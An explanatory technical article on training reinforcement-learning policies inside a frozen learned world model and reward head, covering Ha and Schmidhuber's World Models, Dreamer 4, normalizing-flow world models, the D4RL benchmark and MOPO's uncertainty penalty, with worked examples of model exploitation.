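# Freezing a pretrained world model and reward head before policy training

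## What it means to freeze a world model and a reward head

Freezing a pretrained world model and reward head is a way to train an agent in stages in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from rewards. Engineers first train a neural network, the world model, to predict how an environment will respond to each action, along with an output, the reward head, that predicts how much reward will follow. They then fix the weights of both so that later training cannot change them, and train the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) on the model's predictions instead of in the environment.

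Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a version of this method to train an agent that dodges fireballs in the video game Doom. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used it for Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play. Much of the method's appeal lies in robotics. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and often human effort, and that a failure may damage an object. Training inside a model avoids that damage, but it doesn't correct the model when the model is wrong, which is the central difficulty of the subject.

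### The decision problem

For example, a workshop might have a year of logs from a robot arm that puts mugs on a shelf, controlled by a hand-written program. The owners want a better policy, but they don't want to break mugs while getting one.

Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the arm, the state holds the joint angles and the position of the mug, and an action is a command to the motors. The reward is 1 when the mug comes to rest upright on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. If the arm has only a camera, an encoder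 (another network) can compress each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent, which serves as the state.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor makes early rewards count for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. A policy that shelves the mug two steps sooner therefore scores slightly better.

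The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return that a policy earns from state $s$ onwards. Nobody knows it in advance, so the agent has to learn an estimate. It could wait for each attempt to end and average the returns. The quicker way is bootstrapping, which updates the estimate after a single step, using the estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

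Suppose the estimate is 0.50 with the mug above the shelf and 0.90 one step later, and the step gives no reward. The target is then $0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$, and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 moves the first estimate up to 0.539. If the 0.90 was too high, this update has spread the error to an earlier state.

### Learning from logs, and the D4RL benchmark

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The policy that collected the data, here the old program, is called the behaviour policy. As Murphy points out, the data cannot show the consequences of actions that nobody took. The logs contain thousands of examples of mugs being lowered gently onto the shelf, but none of a mug being released from ten centimetres up. States and actions unlike those in the training data are off-distribution, and a network's predictions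 for them are unreliable. An agent that can still act in the environment will eventually try an action it overrates and discover the error, which an offline agent cannot do.

Most of the numbers in this literature come from one benchmark, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built for offline learning. It pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers can run the finished policy. The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and reward them for moving forward. The datasets differ in who was driving:

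- "random" comes from an untrained policy;
- "medium" comes from a partly trained one;
- "medium-replay" holds everything recorded while a policy was training up to the medium level (some papers call it "mixed");
- "medium-expert" mixes expert data with weaker data in equal parts.

Scores run on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

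A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Returns are undiscounted, and all datasets for the same body use the same two reference returns. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the benchmark's random and expert returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a policy with an average return of 5,000 scores 42.5. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. In *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), copying the logged actions scores 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data, while SAC, an algorithm designed for online learning, scores −4.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data.

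D4RL scores come from the simulator, not a learned model. This makes them a fair test of training inside a model, because a policy that does well only in the model it was trained in will score badly.

### The three stages

In reinforcement learning, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, a "model" is a transition law together with a reward function. The first stage fits both to the logs by ordinary supervised learning. Each log entry supplies a question, the state and action, and its answer, the next state and reward. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the logs, training looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable:

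$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This formula does not include the policy that will be trained later, so the model becomes accurate where the old program went often, whether or not the new policy will go there.

The second stage fixes $\theta$.

In the third stage the policy trains on imagined rollouts. The computer picks a state from the logs and the policy chooses an action. The world model then supplies a next state and the reward head a reward, and the policy chooses again. After some number of steps $H$ the rollout stops, and a learned value function $V_\psi$ stands in for everything that would have followed. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\phi$ to raise

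$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t) + \gamma^H V_\psi(\hat{s}_H)\right]$$

where the hats mark predictions. The value function's own weights $\psi$ go on changing too, by bootstrapping on the same rollouts. Only the world model and reward head stay still.

In every logged release, the arm's gripper was within a centimetre of the shelf and the mug nearly always ended upright, so a network fitted to those entries may well predict that a mug released at ten centimetres will also end upright. If it does, dropping earns 0.86 in the model and lowering earns 0.84, because dropping saves two steps. Training then moves the policy towards dropping, which breaks mugs in the real workshop. This is called model exploitation. The policy scores well in the learned model because of the model's errors, and does worse in the real environment as a result. The weights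 are fixed and nobody is collecting data, so the model is never corrected with examples of broken mugs.

### Frozen weights, stop-gradients and alternating training

Papers use similar words for three different arrangements, and the differences decide what a result can show about freezing.

Frozen weights do not change for the rest of training. If the reward head gives 0.7 for a given latent and action on the first day of policy training, it still gives 0.7 on the last day.

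A stop-gradient is much narrower than freezing. Neural networks learn from gradients, the derivatives of a loss with respect to each weight. A stop-gradient blocks one loss's gradients from reaching one component, but other losses can still train that component. Engineers might stop the policy's loss from changing the arm's encoder while a loss for predicting camera images continues to change it. The latent for a given picture of a mug would then still drift. *Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, puts a stop-gradient around the targets for the value function. This lets the loss move the value network's predictions towards the targets without moving the targets towards the predictions, but the network's weights still change at every update.

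Alternating training freezes the world model only temporarily. In a repeating loop, the first Dreamer updates the world model on past experience, holds it fixed while updating the policy and value function on imagined rollouts, and at intervals acts in the real environment to collect more experience. Hafner and colleagues describe the world model as fixed while the agent learns behaviours. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second Dreamer, describes it the same way, and *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) says that Dreamer "freezes the world model while learning behaviors". These descriptions apply to one phase of the loop. The model and its reward predictor change continually over a whole training run, so success with such an agent is not evidence that a permanent freeze is safe.

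Murphy describes alternating training as a game between two players. One picks the policy that earns the most in the current model, and the other picks the model that best predicts what happens when that policy runs in the real environment. Near an equilibrium, the model is accurate on the states the policy visits, and no other policy would do much better in the model. Together, these conditions bound the policy's shortfall in the real environment. With a permanent freeze, the model player moves only once, in response to the behaviour policy. The trained policy may still become the best available in the model, but without a further safeguard, the model's accuracy on the states that policy visits depends on the coverage of the logs and on luck.

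In its last training phase, Dreamer 4 updates only the policy and value heads, and fully freezes the reward head and the large network beneath all of these heads. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap add that training the whole network brings small further gains but takes more compute, and that the losses for dynamics, reward and the original policy must then stay on to preserve what those parts do. Freezing preserves the reward head with less compute.

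### Gradients pass through a frozen model

It would be natural to think that a frozen model is sealed off from the policy's training. It is not. Suppose the reward head scores the predicted next state. The effect of the policy's weights on that score follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{r}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \hat{r}}{\partial \hat{s}'} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{s}'}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \phi}$$

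The first two factors are derivatives of the reward head and the world model with respect to their inputs. Computing them does not change $\theta$. Freezing only means that the optimiser never applies the derivative with respect to $\theta$. The first Dreamer trained its policy this way, by backpropagating gradients through the fixed dynamics.

At each update, the gradient therefore gives the optimiser the small change in the action that would most raise the predicted reward, and it is just as precise where the prediction is wrong. If the arm's model wrongly adds 0.002 to the predicted reward for every degree of wrist tilt, the gradient will push the policy towards tilting the wrist.

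A policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes even when no gradients pass through the model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom controller by evolutionary search, which uses no gradients. It tries many settings of the weights and keeps those with the best total scores. In early experiments, the controller still found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing. Any method that selects policies by their score in the model will favour those that profit from its mistakes, and gradients make the search more efficient.

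### What each system learns as reward

Most of the early well-known systems did not learn a reward model and freeze it. In the 2018 car-racing experiment, the world model was trained without rewards. It supplied compressed observations and predictive features to a controller that drove in the real game environment and trained on the real score. The Doom agent did train inside its world model, which learned to predict the next latent and whether the agent would die in the next frame, but its reward was simply the number of steps it survived.

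The two offline methods from 2020, *MOReL* and *MOPO*, both penalize the policy for entering regions where the model is unreliable, but they handle the reward differently. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the reward function is known and notes that it could be learned if it were not. *MOPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption in its theory, but in its implementation the network predicts the reward together with the next state.

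| System | Learned as reward | What the policy trains on | Model fixed throughout policy training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, 2018 (Ha and Schmidhuber) | Nothing | The real environment's reward | Yes |
| Doom, 2018 (Ha and Schmidhuber) | Whether the agent dies next | Imagined steps survived | Yes |
| First Dreamer, 2019 (Hafner and colleagues) | A reward model | Predicted reward | No, it alternates |
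| MOReL, 2020 (Kidambi and colleagues) | Nothing; reward assumed known | Known reward, with a large negative reward for entering unknown regions | Yes |
| MOPO, 2020 (Yu and colleagues) | Nothing in the theory; a predicted reward in the implementation | Predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty | Yes |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 (Hafner and colleagues) | A reward head, from labelled events in human play | Predicted reward | Yes |

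Only MOPO's implementation and Dreamer 4 train a policy against a learned reward that stays frozen throughout, with the Doom agent as a borderline case. The early work therefore provides good evidence about errors in predicted dynamics but rather little about errors in a frozen reward head. MOPO's guarantee, as proved, covers only errors in predicting the next state. Yu and colleagues suggest extending it to a learned reward by treating the reward as part of the state, so that the estimate of the model's error has to bound errors in both the reward and the next state.

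### Where researchers disagree

Researchers have taken four views since 2018. Some hold that a frozen model is safe enough for training a policy if the model is sufficiently good. Others accept the freeze but subtract reward wherever the model seems uncertain. Critics of those penalties argue that the real problem is often overestimated values, or that the penalties make policies too conservative. A fourth group rejects a permanent freeze, arguing that the model and the reward head must keep learning as the policy changes.

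The disagreement is about three empirical questions. The first is whether a frozen reward head's outputs still mean the same thing when the policy reaches states absent from the head's training data. The second is whether policies mainly exploit errors in the dynamics, the reward or the value estimates. The third is whether uncertainty estimates are high where those errors occur.

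## The view that a policy can be trained inside a frozen model

Ha and Schmidhuber stated that a world model should be able to replace the environment if it is accurate enough for its purpose and complete enough for the problem. The model has to be right about whatever separates good policies from bad ones, but it doesn't have to be perfect or cover states that no sensible policy would visit.

### The case for training in stages

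Supervised learning is the most dependable part of the process because each log entry has a fixed target and held-out logs show when to stop training. In reinforcement learning, the data change with the policy, and bootstrapped targets change with the value function. Training in stages keeps this instability out of the networks that handle images and prediction. Freezing those networks also keeps the policy's environment the same throughout training, so a rising score reflects a change in the policy rather than the environment.

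The policy can be very small. When a score arrives only at the end of an attempt, the learning algorithm must determine which actions and weights were responsible for it. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that this credit assignment problem makes large networks hard to train by reinforcement learning, so they put almost all of their agent's capacity into the world model. In their car-racing agent, the controller (their word for the policy) has 867 of roughly 4.77 million weights.

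Separate training was also fast, taking less than an hour on one graphics processor for each of the two networks in the car-racing world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the same work, add that the predictor needs only the images' latents, so whole episodes of 1,000 frames fit into large training batches. An encoder trained without rewards can also be reused unchanged for a new task, whereas one trained to predict a particular task's rewards may need retraining.

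For the workshop with the robot arm, the attraction is that the policy can make its early mistakes where no mugs break.

The weakest argument for the view is that engineers can test each part separately. They can decode a latent and inspect the image, compare predicted latents with logged ones, and test the reward head on held-out labelled examples. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a world model into an encoder, a dynamics network and a decoder, each of which can fail independently outside its training data. Because they run in sequence, later stages amplify early errors. A reward head that passes its own test on real latents may still score incorrectly the latents that a faulty dynamics network predicts.

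A test can also measure the wrong thing. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom, which doesn't affect survival, but failed to reproduce the road tiles that earn the driver points in the racing game.

### How the 2018 agent works

Ha and Schmidhuber built the agent in four steps, and used nearly the same recipe for both games.

1. An agent acting at random played 10,000 episodes, while the program recorded every frame and action.
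2. An image encoder, a variational autoencoder, learned to compress each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a short latent $z$ and to rebuild the frame from it. The latent has 32 numbers for car racing and 64 for Doom.
3. A recurrent network learned to predict the next latent from the current latent, the action and its own memory $h$, which summarises the frames so far.
4. An evolutionary search looked for good controller weights, with the other two networks fixed.

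The controller is a single linear layer:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

For car racing, $z$ has 32 numbers and $h$ has 256. The policy computes three outputs (steering, acceleration and brake), each from all 288 numbers plus a constant, so it has 867 weights. The search method, CMA-ES, draws 64 candidate sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each over 16 episodes, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that did best. It needs only the total score of each episode.

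The racing agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 random tracks. A score of 900 counts as solving the task, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard had 838 ± 11. The agent did much worse without the predictor's memory. A controller that received only the current latent wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 ± 251. Adding a hidden layer raised its average only to 788 ± 141.

This result provides little evidence about training inside a frozen model, because the controller in the racing experiment was trained in the real game and the world model supplied only its inputs. With 64 candidates, 16 episodes each and 1,800 generations, the search used about 1.8 million real episodes. Running that many on physical hardware would be infeasible, which is a good argument for moving the training into a model.

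### The Doom experiment

In the Doom task, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller inside the world model and used the real game only to collect the random episodes and test the finished controller.

An imagined episode ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. The controller trains only on latents, so the imagined game doesn't require images.

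The model learned from random play to move the player in the right direction, stop the player at the walls and track several fireballs at once. But it couldn't keep the number of monsters constant.

Early on, the controller found a way to move that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it fade. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case among 26 surprises from machine learning research, and describes a learned model's blind spots as new laws of physics for the agent.

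Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the problem partly to the controller's access to the predictor's internal memory, which supplies 1,024 of its 1,088 inputs in Doom. The other 64 are the latent. In the real game, this memory only summarises frames the player has seen, and changing it has no effect on the monsters. In the imagined game, it also determines what happens next, so the controller could read the game engine's internal state and choose actions that altered it.

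### Temperature as a guard against exploitation

Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The predictor doesn't output a single next latent. For each number in the latent it outputs five bell curves with weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, and the program draws a value from the mixture. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, alters the draw:

$$\pi_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\pi_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 \;\rightarrow\; \tau\,\sigma_k^2$$

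At temperature $\tau = 1$, outcomes occur with the probabilities the predictor estimates. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcome, and higher temperatures give more weight to rare ones. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in the real game 100 times.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
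| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At $\tau = 0.10$ the controller nearly always survived to the limit in the model, but did slightly worse than random play in the game. As a simplified example, suppose the predictor puts a weight of 0.1 on a monster firing and 0.9 on it staying still. Under the formula, the monster fires 10% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 1.2% of the time at 0.5, and about once in 3.5 billion draws at 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters at this last setting failed to fire whatever the agent did. This failure differs from the fireball trick because the controller could survive without exploiting anything. Every set of weights survived, so the search could not favor one that could dodge.

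Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back (at 1.15, the monster in the example fires 13% of the time). It probably also disrupts tricks like the one that extinguished fireballs, which depend on moving the predictor's memory through a particular series of states. With more noise in each step, the same movements no longer reliably lead to the same state, and only behaviour that works across many variations keeps a high score.

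Too much noise also hurts, because fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies through bad luck alone, which makes its score a less reliable measure of how well it played. The score of the controller trained at 1.30 dropped to 753 in the real game, although its results varied much less from one game to the next.

The temperature still has to be chosen, and scores in the model don't help. They fall with every increase in temperature, so anyone relying on them would pick 0.10, the worst setting in the table. The best setting, 1.15, can be identified only from the real scores. Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a setting to tune, and their comparison took 500 real games. Those were easy to run in Doom, but the same comparison with the robot arm would take 500 attempts on real mugs, 200 of them under policies no better than random. The experiment therefore doesn't support the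 strongest form of the view, because although the controller learned without real trials, choosing the conditions under which it learned well took several hundred. Ha and Schmidhuber also say that random play sufficed because the tasks were simple, and they propose repeated rounds of data collection for harder ones.

### Later tests of the 2018 design

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, rebuilt the agent and trained it entirely inside its model in both games. In Doom, with no temperature adjustment, their controller averaged 849 ± 499 over 1,000 real games, close to the original 868 at a temperature of 1.00. They therefore reproduced the basic transfer from model to game, but could not reproduce the gain from raising the temperature.

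Wellmer and Kwok did find a gain from another kind of randomness, dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. They used it while training the predictor and kept it on while training the controller. The selection changed at every step, so the controller trained on a constantly changing version of the model. The controller's Doom score rose to 933 ± 552.

Car racing was a harder test and closer to the design in question, because the model also had to learn the reward. The training data came from an expert policy that averaged 885 ± 63, with random actions mixed in a tenth of the time. A controller trained only in the model averaged 388 ± 157 on the real tracks, less than half the expert's score. Dropout raised the average to 610 ± 267.

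The model trained with dropout was less accurate than the ordinary one, with a loss of 3.57 against 3.10 on held-out data from a lightly simplified version of the racing game. When dropout was switched off during the controller's practice, the controller scored −36, little better than random driving. The benefit came from having to succeed in many slightly different models, each somewhat wrong. Choosing the world model with the lower prediction error would therefore have produced the worse driver. As with temperature, dropout was useful only up to a limit, somewhere between 10% and 20% of units, which Wellmer and Kwok found by testing controllers in the real games.

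### Dreamer 4

The 2018 model was small, and its data came from random play. Dreamer 4 tests the same view with a far better model and data. Its world model has two billion weights, and Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions recorded. As in 2018, the policy never acts in the real game during training.

World model pretraining begins with an encoder that learns to compress video frames into latents and rebuild them, with up to 90% of each image hidden. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the latents of future frames from past latents and actions. The transformer generates each frame by removing noise in four passes, compared with 64 in a standard design. This lets it generate 21 frames a second on one graphics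 processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs. Most of the training video doesn't need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the improvement in image accuracy that a full set of labels brings.

**Fitting the policy and reward heads.** The second phase adds inputs that specify which of 20 tasks to pursue, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. One small head learns to predict the player's next actions from these inputs, and another learns to predict the rewards, which are 0 or 1 and come from events in the recordings. At this point, the policy is trained only to copy what players did.

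Two precautions in this phase keep the model from predicting success too often. The parts of the network that predict the future don't receive the task inputs, so asking for a diamond doesn't raise the predicted chance that one appears. And while the policy learns from recordings in which the player succeeded, the prediction loss applies only to an even sample of all recordings, because training mainly on successes would bias the predictions.

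**Reinforcement learning in imagination.** In the third phase, with the transformer and reward head frozen, imagined rollouts start from moments in the recordings. Training asks whether each imagined action turned out better or worse than a new value head expected. The difference between the return $R_t$ and the estimate $v_t$ is the advantage:

$$A_t = R_t - v_t$$

Most methods push harder on actions with larger advantages. Dreamer 4 looks only at the sign. It sorts the imagined states into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the advantage was zero or more, and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it was negative, and minimises

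$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

The first term makes actions that did worse than expected less likely, and the second makes actions that did better than expected more likely. The two terms have equal weight because $\alpha = 0.5$. Hafner and colleagues chose this objective so that tasks with different reward scales would count equally in training.

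The sign-only objective also changes how reward errors affect training. A single very high reward cannot dominate an update, though it can still turn the advantages of earlier steps positive. But the objective does not reduce the effect of small errors. In the workshop, lowering the mug was worth 0.84 in the model and dropping it 0.86. If the value head predicts 0.84, dropping the mug has an advantage of 0.02, and the objective reinforces it as strongly as if the advantage were 2.

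The third term of the objective is the main protection against the dropped mug. Before imagined training begins, Hafner and colleagues make a frozen copy of the cloned policy, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from this copy, and it grows quickly when the new policy gives high probability to actions that the copy would almost never take. Suppose the new policy chooses an action 90% of the time and $\beta = 0.3$. The penalty is about 0.24 if the copy chose that action 30% of the time, and about 1.77 if the copy chose it once in a thousand times. Hafner and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. It also keeps the policy near the recordings, where the frozen model and reward head had data to learn from.

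### What imagined training added in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran the finished agent in 1,000 real episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. They compared it with three cloned policies: one trained from scratch, one built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and Dreamer 4's policy before imagined training.

| Item obtained (% of episodes) | Clone from scratch | Clone from Gemma 3 | Clone from the world model | After imagined training |
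|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The last two columns are the fairest test of the view because they compare the same policy before and after practice in the frozen model. Success with the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance would produce over 1,000 episodes, and the average time to make one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Success rates for easy items barely changed, and a few fell by up to about one percentage point. The finished agent also obtained a diamond in only seven episodes (0.7%), but none of the clones ever did, and neither had any earlier agent trained only on recordings.

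Imagined training accounts for less than half of the total improvement. The iron pickaxe score rose 28.4 points from the clone trained from scratch to the final agent, and 16.3 of those points came from starting the clone with the world model's weights. Much of the pretrained model's benefit came from interpreting the screen better.

The agent also had help with planning during evaluation, when it followed a fixed list of 25 steps, starting with ten logs and ending with the diamond. Its discount factor of 0.997 reduces a reward 1,200 actions (one minute) away to about 3% of its value. The policy therefore learned short tasks in imagination, and the list put them in order. Short tasks leave less time for the model's errors to build up.

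Hafner and colleagues tested the model directly by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. In that older model, whole structures appeared after the player placed a few blocks. Hafner and colleagues still describe Dreamer 4's model as far from a full copy of the game. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change.

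However, thousands of policy updates amount to a search for flaws in the model, whereas a person trying to build a wall isn't looking for them. The updates found no flaws that mattered, possibly because the model was accurate, the tasks were short or training pulled the policy towards the cloned one. The published ablations compare training stages and model designs, but none removes this pull, so they can't separate these explanations.

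### Task heads on frozen features

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, separate the stages more completely. They train a world model without rewards, freeze it, and then fit small heads that predict reward and the end of an episode from its internal features. Their encoder is a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards exactly, so a latent keeps all the information in the image. Their predictor outputs a distribution over next latents, and the program samples from it, as in the 2018 work.

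The model's first test was Flappy Bird, where a bird must pass between pipes. A search chose each move, and no policy was trained. The search used the frozen heads to compare imagined sequences of 40 actions, and the bird took the first action of the best sequence. It passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. With either of two comparison models, which predict a single next latent instead of a distribution, the bird never got past the second pipe.

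One collision shows what went wrong for the comparison models. Given the real frame just before impact, the heads gave a probability of death of 0.99 for the flow model and 1.00 for both comparison models. Given the latents that each model had predicted six steps ahead, the probability was still 0.97 for the flow model but only 0.07 and 0.05 for the comparison models. All three heads would have passed a test on real frames, but two failed to detect the crash from predicted latents, which no longer contained the signs of it.

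Li and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game Boxing is the closer parallel to Dreamer 4. The return in Boxing is points scored minus points conceded, and they made the opponent act at random half the time. They cloned a policy from about a million recorded steps, then improved it in the frozen model for 20,000 updates, with a penalty for moving away from the clone. They repeated the procedure with two other 2026 world models, LeWM and SMWM, which both predict a single next latent. Each result below is an average over 50 real games.

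| World model | Run | Cloned policy | After imagined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 1 | 7.68 | 86.52 |
| | 2 | 9.30 | 77.64 |
| | 3 | 10.58 | 67.96 |
| LeWM | 1 | 7.54 | −54.80 |
| | 2 | 7.52 | −42.30 |
| | 3 | 5.46 | −8.46 |
| SMWM | 1 | 16.84 | 54.64 |
| | 2 | 14.24 | 70.26 |
| | 3 | 15.86 | −2.56 |

Imagined training with the flow model turned a mediocre boxing policy into a strong one every time. With LeWM it made the policy worse every time, despite the penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. The reward heads' errors on held-out data were little help in predicting this failure. In the first run they were 0.024 for the flow model, 0.029 for LeWM and 0.027 for SMWM.

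Li and colleagues thought the flow model's advantage might come from the noise they add to its input images, so they retrained the other two models with the same noise. LeWM still failed. SMWM's reward head became very slightly more accurate, but its policy's real return dropped from 54.64 to 15.86. The policy's imagined reward rose from 0.135 to 0.362 per step, and the policy moved about twice as far from the clone. This was a single run, but the results fit the pattern of model exploitation.

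Their preferred explanation is that sampling from a distribution keeps alternative futures available. Two other models that sample, JEDI and a version of DreamerV3 (Dreamer 4's predecessor), also improved their policies and kept the gains, although their imagined states drifted far from real ones. The explanation also fits the Doom results, where a temperature near zero made the model almost deterministic and ruined the policy. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that sampling is the reason.

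The learning curves for LeWM and SMWM rose, then fell. Stopping training early would have kept some of the gain, but only tests in the real game showed when the decline began.

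## The view that the policy must be penalised where the frozen model is uncertain

An engineer who has only logs can't test a policy in the real environment to decide when to stop training. Supporters of this view want to estimate the model's error on each prediction and reduce the policy's reward wherever that estimate is high.

### No new data will correct the model

When an online agent tries an action that its model overrates, the worse-than-predicted result is added to the training data, where it can help correct the model. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that an offline agent cannot explore to make this correction. The overestimate stays in the frozen weights, and every policy update can exploit it again. Kidambi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a policy planned in a model fitted to logged data, without safeguards,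 could perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

Working offline reverses the role of uncertainty. Many online algorithms add a bonus for actions they have rarely tried, in order to learn about them. Pessimistic value iteration, an offline method, subtracts the same term as a penalty. In a problem with few states, a program can set the penalty by counting how often each action appears in the logs. A robot arm is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so its engineers need another measure of how far to trust the model.

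Dreamer 4 protects its policy by pulling it towards a cloned policy, which doesn't require a measure of the model's uncertainty. But Kidambi and colleagues warn that tying a policy to the behaviour policy can be too conservative. The model may predict the results of an action well even if that action is absent from the logs. If the logs show the arm lowering mugs at 5 and at 10 centimetres a second, a model can probably predict what happens at 7, even though the old program never chose that speed. A penalty for model error would permit 7 and, if the error estimate is reasonably accurate, still discourage dropping the mug.

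### MOPO's lower bound

Yu and colleagues derive their penalty from a formula for how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its real return. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average return in the real environment and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average return in the model, and suppose the reward function is known.

Imagine running the policy in the model for $j$ steps and then switching to the real environment for good. Call the average return $W_j$. With no steps in the model, $W_0$ is the real return $J(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches $\hat{J}(\pi)$. The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, which comes from the real environment in one and from the model in the other. Both then continue in the real environment, so all that matters is the real value of the state in which each one lands:

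$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Adding up these differences for every $j$ makes the intermediate terms cancel, which is why the result is known as the telescoping lemma:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{T},\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} \Delta(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The states in this sum are the ones the policy visits in the model, so a computer can generate them, but it can't calculate $\Delta$, which depends on the real transition law and the real value function.

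The next step is therefore to replace $\Delta$ with an upper bound that depends only on the model's error. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state's value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A wrong prediction can distort the value by at most that amount times the share of probability the model puts on the wrong outcomes. This share is the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, which is 0 when the predicted and true distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

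Yu and colleagues then assume that someone can supply an "admissible" error estimator, a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $D_{TV}$ for every state and action. With $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, it follows that

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{T},\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] = \tilde{J}(\pi)$$

A policy that scores 60 in the model on the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$ will therefore earn at least 60 in the real environment.

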